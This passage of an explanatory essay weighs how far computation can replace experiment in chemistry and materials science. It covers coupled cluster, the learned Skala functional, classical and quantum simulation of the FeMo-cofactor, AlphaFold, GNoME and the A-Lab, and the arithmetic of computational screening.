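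The most widely used version, CCSD(T), solves for single and double moves and estimates the effect of triple moves. Its computing time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size. Doubling the molecule multiplies the time by 128, so a one-hour calculation takes more than five days, and doubling it again takes nearly two years. Solving fully for triple moves raises the exponent to eight, and adding full quadruple moves raises it to ten. Including every possible move would give the exact answer for the chosen orbitals, but the computing time would grow exponentially with the molecule's size.

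Coupled cluster therefore lets chemists gain accuracy by using more computing time, in a way that DFT does not. The series usually converges quickly when one configuration dominates the true state, as it does in most stable molecules made of light elements. Luise and colleagues describe protocols based on CCSD(T) as accurate to within 1 kcal/mol of experiment for these molecules. The series converges much more slowly when several configurations matter about equally, and chemists then need other methods, such as DMRG.

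### Skala, a functional learned from coupled cluster

titotal left open whether machine learning might produce better approximations. Skala, a functional from Luise and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, is now good evidence that it can. They trained it on about 400,000 differences in energy between molecules, atoms and arrangements of the same atoms, nearly all calculated with coupled cluster or methods of similar accuracy. The expensive calculations covered small systems, and the researchers had to do them only once. Anyone can then apply the functional to much larger molecules at the cost of ordinary DFT.

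Skala multiplies the integrand of the LDA exchange formula by a factor that a small neural network computes at each point. The network combines information from many points around each atom, so the factor at one point can depend on the density elsewhere. When the researchers removed this dependence, the average error roughly doubled.

The researchers trained Skala in two stages. A DFT program uses its functional repeatedly to find the density, and an untrained network would disrupt this loop, so they first trained Skala on fixed densities from B3LYP, with the coupled-cluster energy differences as the target. In a shorter second stage, Skala found its own densities. The researchers checked these against accurate values for the charge distribution in 151 structures, and the densities improved along with the energies.

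The current version of Skala has a weighted average error of 2.80 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V. It is the most accurate of the eight functionals on 32 of the 55 sets. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, its error is 1.23 kcal/mol over the full set of 200 and 0.92 for molecules in which one configuration dominates, which is within chemical accuracy. On a graphics processor, Skala's exchange-correlation step takes at most about 30% longer than that of a conventional functional without orbital exchange. Hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala for the same step.

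Skala is strongest in main-group chemistry. Its training data contain little on transition metals, all of it from single atoms, and it does about as well as established functionals on selected tests with those metals. Luise and colleagues consider molecules with several important configurations a harder problem, because nobody can yet produce accurate training energies for them in large numbers.

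*Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange—Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (Pöschel, Pototschnig and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 100 reactions run in CP2K, a widely used program for simulating molecules and materials. The average error was 1.255 kcal/mol, compared with 1.243 from the reference program, and all of the calculations converged.

*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) then extended Skala to crystals, although its training data included none. On 15 semiconductors and insulators, Skala's average band-gap error was 0.43 eV, compared with 1.41 eV for LDA and 0.44 eV for the hybrid HSE. Skala's error rose to 0.78 eV with a treatment that takes less computation because it leaves out the inner electrons.

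Skala was less accurate for crystal structures. In another test, it underestimated the size of all ten crystals, making each edge of the repeating cube too short by an average of 0.07 to 0.08 ångströms. For lithium chloride, the edges were about 3% too short, which made the volume about 9% too small. The band-gap test avoided this problem by using measured structures.

### Which decisions can tolerate the errors

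Suppose a team wants a semiconductor for a green LED. The gap largely sets the colour, and a gap of 2.3 eV gives green light of about 540 nanometres. If the calculation is off by 0.3 eV, the average error of the best *GW* method, the real device could be blue (about 480 nanometres) or orange-red (620). A 1% error, titotal's standard, would shift the colour by about 5 nanometres. The team could not use the *GW* calculation to choose its final material, but it could discard every candidate with a computed gap below 1.5 or above 3.1 eV and lose few good ones.

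Chemical reactions are less forgiving, because their speed depends exponentially on the barrier, the energy that molecules need in order to react:

rate = A × exp(−barrier / RT)

Here *T* is the absolute temperature, *R* is the gas constant and *A* is a factor that varies much less than the exponential. At room temperature *RT* is 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of exp(1.4/0.593), or about ten. Luise and colleagues report errors for a standard set of 76 barriers, which translate into rates as follows:

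| Functional | Average barrier error (kcal/mol) | Factor in the rate at 25 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| revPBE | 7.84 | 560,000 |
| r²SCAN | 7.01 | 140,000 |
| B3LYP (hybrid) | 5.10 | 5,500 |
| Skala | 1.75 | 19 |
| ωB97M-V (hybrid) | 1.33 | 9 |
| M06-2X (hybrid) | 1.22 | 8 |

Skala is less accurate than the best hybrids here, although its overall score is better. None of these functionals could replace a measurement for an engineer who needs a rate to within 10%, which would require a barrier accurate to about 0.06 kcal/mol. Chemical accuracy is a much looser standard that allows an error in the rate of about a factor of five.

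A rough estimate of the barrier is good enough if its likely error wouldn't change the decision. With a typical value for *A*, a molecule with a barrier of 40 kcal/mol would take about a billion years to react at room temperature. If the true barrier were 5 kcal/mol lower, it would still take more than 200,000 years, so a chemist can safely rule the reaction out. For a barrier of 20 kcal/mol the predicted time is about a minute, but with an error of up to 5 kcal/mol in either direction, the true time could be anywhere from a fiftieth of a second to four days. Errors matter less at higher temperatures. At 1,000 kelvin, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol only doubles or halves the rate.

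Comparisons between similar reactions can be more accurate than either prediction alone. If a functional puts the barrier 4 kcal/mol too low for one catalyst and 3.5 too low for a close relative, both predicted rates are wrong by a factor of several hundred, but their ratio is wrong by a factor of only 2.3. A team ranking variants of one catalyst can therefore use a functional that is too inaccurate to predict how fast a reactor will run. The errors are less likely to match when the variants contain different transition metals, and coupled cluster may not be accurate enough to check the functional for those variants.

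## Whether difficult molecules need exponential effort

Molecules with several transition-metal atoms are a good place to look for exponential computing time, because DFT and coupled cluster both have trouble with them. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022), Lee, Lee and colleagues used such molecules to examine the common assumption that, for typical problems in chemistry, a quantum computer could find the ground-state energy in polynomial time, while an ordinary computer would need exponential time even with the best approximate methods.

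The claim about ordinary computers is the one that matters for the argument from computing requirements. Lee and colleagues measured how the amount of computation grows in a range of examples. They did not try to prove or disprove the claim, partly because nobody has defined "typical" chemistry precisely.

### Iron-sulfur clusters and DMRG

Their hardest examples were iron-sulfur clusters, which carry electrons in living cells. They could solve the model exactly for clusters with two metal atoms, but for those with four and eight they used the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG).

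DMRG arranges the orbitals in a line. If you cut the line at any point, you can write the joint state as a sum of terms, each pairing one state of the orbitals on the left with one state of those on the right. When the two sides are only weakly entangled, a few terms approximate the joint state closely. DMRG keeps at most *D* terms at each cut, where *D* is called the bond dimension. Each orbital has four possible states (empty, one spin-up electron, one spin-down electron, or both), so the method stores at most 4*D*² numbers per orbital. With 76 orbitals and *D* = 18,000, that is about 100 billion numbers in total, compared with 3.6 × 10³⁵ for the full list of configurations.

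The program sweeps back and forth along the line, adjusting the numbers to lower the energy, and the time per sweep grows roughly as *D*³. The energy it finds is never below the model's true ground-state energy, and it gets closer as *D* rises. In the worst case, 76 orbitals could need a *D* of around 10²³, so DMRG does not avoid exponential growth in computing time in general, but it helps when the actual state is much less entangled than it could be.

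Lee and colleagues used these calculations to find the weight of a single configuration, which is its share of the ground state. The weight fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms. In the iron-molybdenum cofactor, the largest weight was only about 10⁻⁷. This is discouraging for any method that starts from one configuration, but it does not show that every method needs exponential time.

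### Classical methods that scale well

In most organic molecules one electron configuration dominates, and calculations on them have scaled much better. Lee and colleagues ran a local version of coupled cluster, which saves work because distant electrons depend only weakly on each other. On alkanes, which are chains of carbon and hydrogen, the computing time grew almost linearly from 20 to 120 carbon atoms. For chains of up to 20 carbons, they could also compare the results with measured heats of formation, and the error per carbon stayed constant. Similar programs can treat a fragment of a photosynthetic protein complex with thousands of electrons on a few processor cores.

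Even if the error per carbon is constant, the total error grows with the length of the chain. To keep the total fixed, the error per carbon at 120 carbons would have to be one sixth of the error per carbon at 20. For a nitrogen molecule, the error of coupled cluster fell as a power of the computing time. If that holds for larger molecules of the same kind, the computing time needed to keep the total error fixed also grows polynomially with the size of the molecule.

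Strongly correlated materials, in which many configurations matter, are a tougher test. Lee and colleagues used simplified models of them because realistic calculations took too much computation. For a model of a magnet with 27 to 1,000 sites, a relative of DMRG took time roughly proportional to the number of sites, with nearly constant relative error. For the two-dimensional Hubbard model, their results went only up to 64 sites. The error shrank as a power of the bond dimension and depended only weakly on the number of sites.

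They concluded that nobody had yet found evidence for a general exponential quantum advantage in finding ground-state energies. They added that the unsolved problems may require an amount of computation that is polynomial but still impractically large. Their evidence was weakest for the cofactor, since no classical calculation had come close to chemical accuracy for it.

### The iron-molybdenum cofactor

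The cofactor is the part of the enzyme nitrogenase where nitrogen from the air becomes ammonia. Its core contains seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulfurs and a carbon. The metal atoms have many unpaired electrons, so some researchers suggested that classical computers could not simulate the molecule. From 2017 on, designers of quantum algorithms used it as their standard benchmark. Earlier DMRG calculations on the 113-electron, 76-orbital model had an estimated error of about 63 kcal/mol.

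In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues reduced the estimated error for this model to about 1 kcal/mol by treating the problem as a search among many fairly simple states (*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*).

The unpaired electrons on each iron atom act together like a small magnet. In the states they considered, three of the seven magnets point against the other four, which allows 35 arrangements. Three of the irons also carry an extra electron. There are 18 ways to choose those irons, and each extra electron can go into any of five orbitals, so the number of starting configurations is

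35 × 18 × 5³ = 78,750

The exact ground state blends several versions of the same pattern of magnets. Zhai and colleagues let their calculations settle on one version and expected this to change the energy by less than 1 kcal/mol. They also gave spin-up and spin-down electrons different orbitals. With both changes, one configuration was usually a good starting point for each candidate state, and the main difficulty was finding the candidate with the lowest energy.

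They started a Hartree-Fock calculation from each of the 78,750 configurations and kept the best 24 for each arrangement, or 840 in all. They then ranked the 840 using coupled cluster with single and double moves, kept 12 to 24 per arrangement for coupled cluster with triple moves, and compared the ranking with DMRG. They ran the most computationally demanding coupled cluster calculations on only three arrangements.

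They calculated the final energy with two methods, DMRG and coupled cluster. DMRG works less well when entanglement is strong, and coupled cluster works less well when the true state is far from its starting configuration. They ran DMRG with bond dimensions from 5,000 to 16,000 and extrapolated to get −22,140.4101 hartrees. For coupled cluster, they included quadruple moves on up to 54 of the orbitals, extrapolated to all 76, and added an estimate for still higher moves taken from a molecule with two irons, which gave −22,140.4111 hartrees. The two results differ by about 0.6 kcal/mol, and the more cautious of their two final error ranges is ±1.25 kcal/mol.

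These results don't guarantee that the extrapolated energy is correct. The lowest strict upper bound, from DMRG with a bond dimension of *D* = 18,000, is 8.76 kcal/mol above it. The true energy cannot be above that bound, but it could be below the estimate if the extrapolation is wrong or the search missed a better state. The DMRG runs took about 2.8 million core-hours. Zhai and colleagues estimate that getting within 1 kcal/mol without extrapolating would take a bond dimension of 393,000 and 4.1 billion core-hours. With perfect efficiency, the Frontier supercomputer could do the original runs in 46 seconds and the larger calculation in 23 hours.

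Calculations like these can miss the lowest-energy state. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) rechecked published DMRG energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. One was 20 kcal/mol too high, in a model with only 23 orbitals. The sweeps can settle on the wrong state and still pass the usual convergence test, and a larger bond dimension does not necessarily fix this. The filtering by Zhai and colleagues guards against this error by trying many starting points. A later neural-network calculation, in *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026), also found no energy for the cofactor lower than their estimate.

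The calculation covers only the resting state of nitrogenase, before the reaction begins, in a model that leaves out many orbitals and the motion of the protein, so it does not explain how the enzyme makes ammonia. To find the mechanism, chemists would need energy differences between many later states. Zhai and colleagues extended a simpler coupled cluster method to 404 orbitals, but they put its uncertainty in ranking the arrangements at about 5 kcal/mol. An error that large in a reaction barrier would change the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of several thousand. Zhai and colleagues still think methods of this kind may be enough to work out the mechanism, because the competing states are each fairly simple individually.

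### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

The cofactor result removes the best-known example of a molecule that seemed to need a quantum computer. But it covers only one molecule of one size, so we can't tell from it how much more computation a cluster twice as large would need.

Koh and colleagues compared seven models using a method that keeps only the most important configurations and estimates the effect of the rest. They aimed for an estimated remainder within chemical accuracy. These were the processor times for one set of runs:

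| Model | Electrons | Orbitals | Core-days | Reached the target? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-iron cluster | 30 | 20 | 23 | yes |
| Four-iron cluster | 54 | 36 | 824 | no |
| Cytochrome P450 | 63 | 58 | 97 | no |
| Ruthenium catalyst, small model | 64 | 56 | 6 | yes |
| Ruthenium catalyst, medium model | 100 | 100 | 30 | yes |
| Iron-molybdenum cofactor | 113 | 76 | 595 | no |
| Ruthenium catalyst, large model | 150 | 150 | 194 | no |

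The four-iron cluster has about half as many electrons as the medium ruthenium model, yet 27 times as much computing was not enough for it. The medium ruthenium model has around 10⁵⁸ configurations, but about 10 million of them were sufficient. The number of configurations, the usual basis for calling exact simulation hopeless, is therefore a very poor guide to how hard a particular molecule is to simulate.

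### Neural-network wavefunctions

DMRG and coupled cluster both need a well-chosen, fixed set of orbitals, but a neural-network wavefunction does not. The network takes the positions of all the electrons as input and returns the value of Ψ, so there is no need to store a table of values.

Training needs no data from experiments or other calculations. The program samples electron positions with probability proportional to Ψ² and calculates HΨ/Ψ at each one. The average of these values is the energy of the trial state. This energy cannot be lower than the true ground-state energy, so the program adjusts the network to reduce it. For the exact state, HΨ/Ψ has the same value everywhere, so the spread of the values shows how far the network is from the exact state, even when the exact energy is unknown.

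*Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduced LAVA, a training method that makes larger networks reliably more accurate, whereas earlier methods tended to stall. For benzene, the error fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.52, so halving the error took nearly four times as many parameters. Extrapolating to zero spread in the computed energy gave total energies within 1 kilojoule per mole (0.24 kcal/mol) of reference values for every molecule tested this way. The largest molecules in the study had 12 atoms.

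LAVA also worked where several configurations compete. When a nitrogen molecule is pulled apart, coupled cluster needs much more work to reach a given accuracy, but the computation LAVA needed scaled about equally well at every distance. For a rearrangement of cyclobutadiene, where earlier theoretical barriers ranged from 3 to 20 kcal/mol, LAVA gave 9.2, within 0.3 kcal/mol of the best results from two unrelated methods. But the default network was too small for one structure of ozone. It converged to a mixture of two states, 3 kcal/mol above the energy that larger networks found.

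With a fixed network, the running time grew as the number of electrons to the power 2.1. Larger molecules needed larger networks to keep chemical accuracy, which raised the power to about 5.2. At that rate, doubling the number of electrons multiplies the time by about 37, compared with 128 for CCSD(T), which may still not reach chemical accuracy.

This is evidence that computing time grows polynomially with the number of electrons, but it covers only a short range. Under the fitted power law, going from the 14 electrons of a nitrogen molecule to the 42 of benzene multiplies the time by about 300. Exponential growth of 23% per electron would give the same factor. Going from 42 to 420 electrons would multiply the time by another 160,000 under the power law, but by about 10³³ under the exponential. Nobody has tested LAVA in that range. *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026)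 puts the usual limit of current programs at tens of electrons. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Quantum States for Ab Initio Quantum Chemistry*, found that accuracy depends jointly on network size and the amount of training, so a larger network alone may not be enough.

### What a quantum computer would add

A quantum computer can hold the joint state directly, using two qubits per orbital, one for each spin. The 76-orbital cofactor model therefore needs 152 error-free qubits for its state, plus more for the calculation.

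The standard algorithm is quantum phase estimation. A state with a definite energy does not change measurably over time, but its phase, a kind of internal angle, turns at a rate proportional to the energy. The quantum computer simulates this evolution and uses extra qubits to measure the rate. The time for one run grows polynomially with the number of orbitals and roughly doubles each time the error is halved.

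The computer has to start in a state close to the ground state. If the starting state is a mixture, each run returns one of several energies at random, and the chance of getting the ground-state energy equals the weight of the ground state in the mixture. With a weight of 10⁻⁷, it would take about 10 million runs on average. At 8.6 hours per run, a recent estimate for the cofactor, that is nearly 10,000 years. The problem gets worse with size. If a molecule has 100 independent parts and the starting state has a weight of 0.9 for each, the weight for the whole molecule is 0.00003.

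One alternative is to start from an easier problem with a known solution and change it slowly into the real one. Lee and colleagues tried this on a small two-iron model. The estimated time for the change varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the easier problem, and the starting problems with short times already included most of the difficult interactions.

Someone therefore has to find a good starting state first, usually with a classical method. Lee and colleagues argue that a classical method that can do this may also be able to find the energy. The cofactor fits their argument. The configuration that Zhai and colleagues found by filtering has an overlap of about 0.45 with their best DMRG state, so a quantum computer might need only a few runs to get an energy within 1 kcal/mol of the lowest. But the same filtering let them estimate the energy without a quantum computer. A quantum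 advantage requires problems with good starting states but no efficient classical method, and *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) describes the boundary of this class as an open debate.

Even without an exponential advantage, a quantum computer could be faster or cheaper for some molecules. The hardware requirements have fallen quickly. Physical qubits are prone to errors, so a machine needs many of them for each reliable qubit. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) reduced that number by packing the reliable qubits more tightly. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) assumed a type of qubit that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. The table also includes an estimate from *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation*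 (2026). The 54-orbital model is an older and easier version of the cofactor.

| Estimate | Orbitals | Physical qubits | Time for one energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low and colleagues, fewest qubits | 54 | 89,000 | under a month |
| Low and colleagues, more qubits | 54 | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days |
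| *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits* | 76 | 4.37 million | 8.7 hours |
| Koh and colleagues, trapped ions | 76 | 6.1 to 15.7 million | 1.4 days |

The smallest qubit estimates assume hardware with very low error rates. Kroell and colleagues ignore one kind of error, which is safe only if it occurs about once in 10¹⁶ operations. Allowing one in 10¹¹ raises the 54-orbital estimate to about 12,000 qubits. Because of the classical result, they also describe the cofactor as a benchmark for comparing designs and no longer as a demonstration of quantum advantage.

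Koh and colleagues compared the costs in dollars, assuming that a quantum computer with millions of qubits would rent for $7,000 an hour, the current price of a 36-qubit machine. Even so, the classical calculation was cheaper for six of their seven models. For the cofactor, the cheaper method depends on whether the DMRG estimate is extrapolated. At their price for processor time, the DMRG estimate would cost about $114,000 with extrapolation and about $168 million without it, while one quantum run of 1.4 days would cost about $230,000. A quantum computer would therefore appeal mainly to someone who does not trust the extrapolation.

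Existing quantum computers do only part of a calculation. In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced that its scientists and others had computed nine molecular configurations of a material for producing fusion fuel, the first known calculation of this kind on a quantum computer. In *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026), quantum hardware generated candidate configurations for the P-cluster, another eight-metal cluster in nitrogenase, which a neural network then corrected and completed. The network took about 7,200 hours on graphics processors. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) describes a simulation of more than a million atoms, run partly on a quantum computer, as "not quite a quantum triumph yet".

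### Simulation as a digital experiment

McClean, Rubin and colleagues (2021) argue in *What the foundations of quantum computer science teach us about chemistry* that direct simulation is best understood as a digital experiment, in which the computer sets up a system, lets it evolve and measures the result. Quantum computers probably have an exponential advantage over classical ones for this task. But the no-fast-forwarding theorem implies that no computer, even a perfect quantum one, can simulate every quantum system in full detail faster than the system itself evolves.

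To see why, suppose that a computer could simulate any hour of evolution in half an hour. It could then simulate a copy of itself running that simulation, which would halve the time again, and repeated nesting would make any computation take almost no time. The theorem assumes that the computer has only about as much memory as it needs to represent the system. Systems with special structure, such as electrons that do not interact, can be exceptions.

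McClean and colleagues give the example of rusting, which can take months, so a fully detailed simulation could take at least as long to show a single reaction. Chemists avoid the wait by using a formula that calculates a reaction's rate from its energy barrier. This is why ground-state energies are so useful, although the formula is based on past measurements.

The speed limit is a serious obstacle to development only for slow processes that nobody knows how to simplify, such as some kinds of corrosion or ageing. It concerns the computer's speed relative to the physical process, and a laboratory may spend far more time making a sample than watching it react. If a reaction step lasts a trillionth of a second, a simulation that runs a trillion times slower than nature still finishes in one second.

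Quantum computers would help less with choosing what to simulate. McClean and colleagues note that most results for searching among designs show at most a quadratic speedup, so an unguided search through a trillion candidates would still take about a million evaluations. They expect quantum computers to serve chemistry mainly by helping to build models that learn from data. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* makes a similar case and suggests that quantum computers may be the only practical source of enough accurate training data.

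Classical methods might supply some of that data sooner, including the energies of transition-metal molecules missing from Skala's training set. The calculation for the two-iron cluster in the comparison by Koh and colleagues took 23 core-days. At their prices, 400,000 calculations of that size, about the number of energy differences in Skala's training set, would cost around $9 million. These calculations would not be enough on their own, because their 20-orbital model leaves out most of the cluster's electrons, and a functional has to account for all of them.

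## What happens when computed candidates are made and tested

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 candidate compounds, of which 100 would work. Testing at random takes about 1,000 tests per success. Suppose a quick calculation passes 80% of the good compounds and 1% of the bad ones. That leaves 80 good compounds and 999 bad ones to test, or about 13 tests per success, almost 99% fewer than testing at random.

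In general, if a calculation passes a share *s* of the *G* good candidates and a share *f* of the *B* bad ones,

tests per success = (*sG* + *fB*) / *sG* = 1 + *fB* / *sG*

When good candidates are rare, *B* is far larger than *G*, and the false positives (bad candidates that pass) account for most of the tests. The gain shrinks quickly as their share rises:

| Share of bad candidates that pass | Candidates left to test | Tests per success |
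| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 180 | 2 |
| 1% | 1,079 | 13 |
| 5% | 5,075 | 63 |
| 10% | 10,070 | 126 |
| 50% | 50,030 | 625 |
| 80% | 80,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the calculation passes good and bad candidates at the same rate, so it is no better than choosing at random. Rejecting good candidates matters much less than passing bad ones. If the calculation passed only 40% of the good candidates and still passed 1% of the bad ones, the laboratory would need 26 tests per success instead of 13.

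A calculation can be selective even when its errors are quite large. Suppose a team needs a band gap of no more than 2 eV, and the computed gaps scatter around the true ones with a standard deviation of 0.3 eV. Keeping only compounds with a computed gap below 2.25 eV retains 80% of those whose true gap is exactly 2 eV, 43% of those at 2.3 eV and 0.6% of those at 3 eV. How much making and testing the calculation saves therefore depends on how many candidates narrowly miss the requirement, and a list of close relatives of a known good compound may contain many of these.

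### Protein structure prediction

Some of the most useful screening models are fitted to data and do not solve the underlying physical equations. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it can do. Simulating the folding directly is slow because the program must move the atoms in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. A protein that folds in a thousandth of a second needs about 500 billion steps, even if the simulation leaves out the electrons and treats chemical bonds as springs.

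AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have deposited their measurements since 1971. For each new protein, the program also looks up related proteins from other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are probably in contact in the folded protein.

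The main test of AlphaFold was CASP, a blind competition held every two years. Teams receive the sequences of proteins and predict their structures, which laboratories have measured but not published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

Later models cover more molecules and run faster. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a structure model and a map of 1.1 billion predicted structures, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). The structure model, ESMFold2, builds on a language model that learned from billions of protein sequences, according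 to Hugging Face's *ESMC 6B*. Sequences are much easier to collect than structures, so this kind of training needs fewer slow measurements.

These models do worse on unfamiliar cases. AlphaFold is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and it often fails to predict the effect of a single mutation. Researchers at the University of Basel tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place with ones that shouldn't bind it, but the models still put ATP in the same pocket. The models had apparently learned where ATP usually goes in proteins of this type, rather than the forces that keep it there. Designers who change a pocket therefore can't safely rely on these predictions.

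### Whether AlphaFold answers the argument from computing cost

A reader of titotal's essay on band gaps objected that AlphaFold more or less refutes it. The reader argued that protein folding also has extremely complicated equations and that earlier approximations were poor, yet a neural network with enough data easily outperformed them. Clever approximations might do the same for electrons, on this view.

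titotal replied that AlphaFold shows only that the limit on accuracy for protein folding was higher than people had thought, and that there is no reason to expect two different problems to be equally hard. He put AlphaFold's accuracy at around 90%, not 99.9%, which he considered similar to DFT. He also guessed that folding was easier to improve on because researchers had been using rules of thumb for it, whereas the equation for electrons is known exactly. At the time he saw little sign that machine learning was about to do the same for band gaps.

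I think titotal is right that success with proteins does not carry over automatically.

But the objection does weaken the inference that, because exact simulation is out of reach, each new case still needs experiments. Natural proteins evolved to fold reliably, so they are probably much easier than the worst case, and AlphaFold needs to handle only such proteins. Machine learning has also made some progress on modelling electrons since then, as Skala shows, though Skala's band gaps are only about as good as those of an established hybrid functional.

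AlphaFold still depends on experiments, because it learned from protein structures that biologists measured over half a century. Replacing that training data would cost about $17 billion, at the common estimate of $100,000 per structure. But biologists only had to make those measurements once, and the model has since used them to predict hundreds of millions of other structures. McClean and colleagues argue that learning from data can be fundamentally more powerful than direct simulation, because measurements record the outcome of physical processes that a computer might be unable to follow step by step.

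### Force fields learned from DFT

A force field gives the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each one, from the positions of the atoms alone. Chemists use it to simulate how atoms move, for example when a liquid flows or lithium travels through a battery. Older force fields use simple formulas, such as springs for bonds. Learned ones replace the formulas with a neural network, which usually adds up a contribution from each atom:

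E = Σ εᵢ(neighbours of atom *i*),  Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

The force Fᵢ is the rate at which the energy falls as atom *i* moves. Each contribution εᵢ depends only on the atoms within a few ångströms, so simulating ten times as many atoms takes about ten times as long, compared with 1,000 times as long for ordinary DFT.

The training data come mostly from DFT. One calculation on 100 atoms is quite informative because it gives an energy and 300 force components. In 2025 Meta and its collaborators released more than 100 million calculations on molecules, which took about 6 billion processor-hours and used ωB97M-V, one of the more accurate hybrid functionals. For a single small molecule such as aspirin, a few hundred coupled cluster calculations can be enough training data.

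A force field trained on DFT inherits the errors of the functional, and it cannot predict a band gap because it does not represent the electrons. It is also less accurate for arrangements of atoms unlike its training data. Several general-purpose force fields for crystals were trained mainly on atoms near their resting positions, and they underestimate the energy of surfaces, defects and atoms squeezing past one another. These errors are mostly in the same direction, so a small number of extra DFT calculations can correct much of them. A team can therefore extend a force field to a new material without waiting for laboratory results, as long as DFT is accurate enough for that material.

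### Computed crystals and a robotic laboratory

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that searches for new crystals. It predicted 2.2 million, about 380,000 of them stable in theory, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). Stable here means that no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) describes how GNoME's neural networks learned from DFT energies, proposed crystals, checked them with more DFT and added the results to their training data.

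By the end, more than 80% of the structures the networks picked passed the DFT check. This rate measures how often one calculation agrees with another, so it doesn't directly show how many of the crystals a chemist could make. DeepMind reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of them, and *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found another 17 that chemists had made recently. These are tiny fractions of the total, but nobody has tried to make most of the rest.

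The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tested computed candidates directly. It mixes powders, heats them and identifies the product by how it scatters X-rays. Its software picks recipes from the published literature and adjusts them after a failure. The targets came from DFT stability calculations by DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. The original paper, published on the same day as GNoME, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days.

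Researchers criticized both results. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recounts that Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Josh Leeman and colleagues examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had made no new materials. They argued that its automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions had not accounted for disorder.

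In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random, whereas GNoME assigns each element its own positions. The DFT calculation applies at absolute zero, so it leaves out the effect of heat, which favours random mixing. If two elements share a set of positions equally, mixing lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin that is 0.06 eV, which can easily decide whether the ordered or disordered version forms. A compound predicted to be ordered may therefore turn out, when made, to be a disordered one that chemists already know. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) checked 35 GNoME compounds that the A-Lab had reported making and found that 22 had disordered relatives already on record.

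Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team later acknowledged the concerns about identification and novelty in *Author Correction*. They checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, leaving four inconclusive, according to the summary in Briefly's *Author correction*. They also clarified that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The corrected abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* gives 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%.

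That is still a high success rate for a robot following computed targets, but it is hard to know how much the calculations contributed, because the team did not run a comparison group of targets that DFT predicted to be unstable, and many targets were close to known compounds. The A-Lab also measured only whether a compound formed, not whether it was useful.

Some later work has measured useful properties. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes Rainbow, a robotic system that ran 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals. It searched for recipes that gave bright, pure light at six target colours, then used the best ones to make batches 30 times larger. Fast experiments guided the search, so the results support laboratory automation more than simulation.

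Finding a way to make a computed material can be harder than finding the material. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven language models searched for materials that conduct heat but not electricity, which chipmakers need in order to stack chips without overheating them. The best model averaged four new materials per run that passed DFT checks. Across all seven models, only one material had a plausible synthesis route. The company is trying to make the materials in its laboratory.

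### Designed proteins

Protein designers can test their predictions more easily than materials scientists can, because cells will make almost any short protein from DNA that encodes it. A common task is to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target. Many drugs work by binding to a protein and blocking it.

Before deep learning, protein designers using physical energy formulas usually had to test thousands of designs per target, and well under 1% of them bound to it. RFdiffusion, a specialised neural network from 2023, reached a 19% success rate in its original tests. By the formula at the start of this section, raising the success rate from 0.2% to 19% reduces the number of tests per success from 500 to about five.

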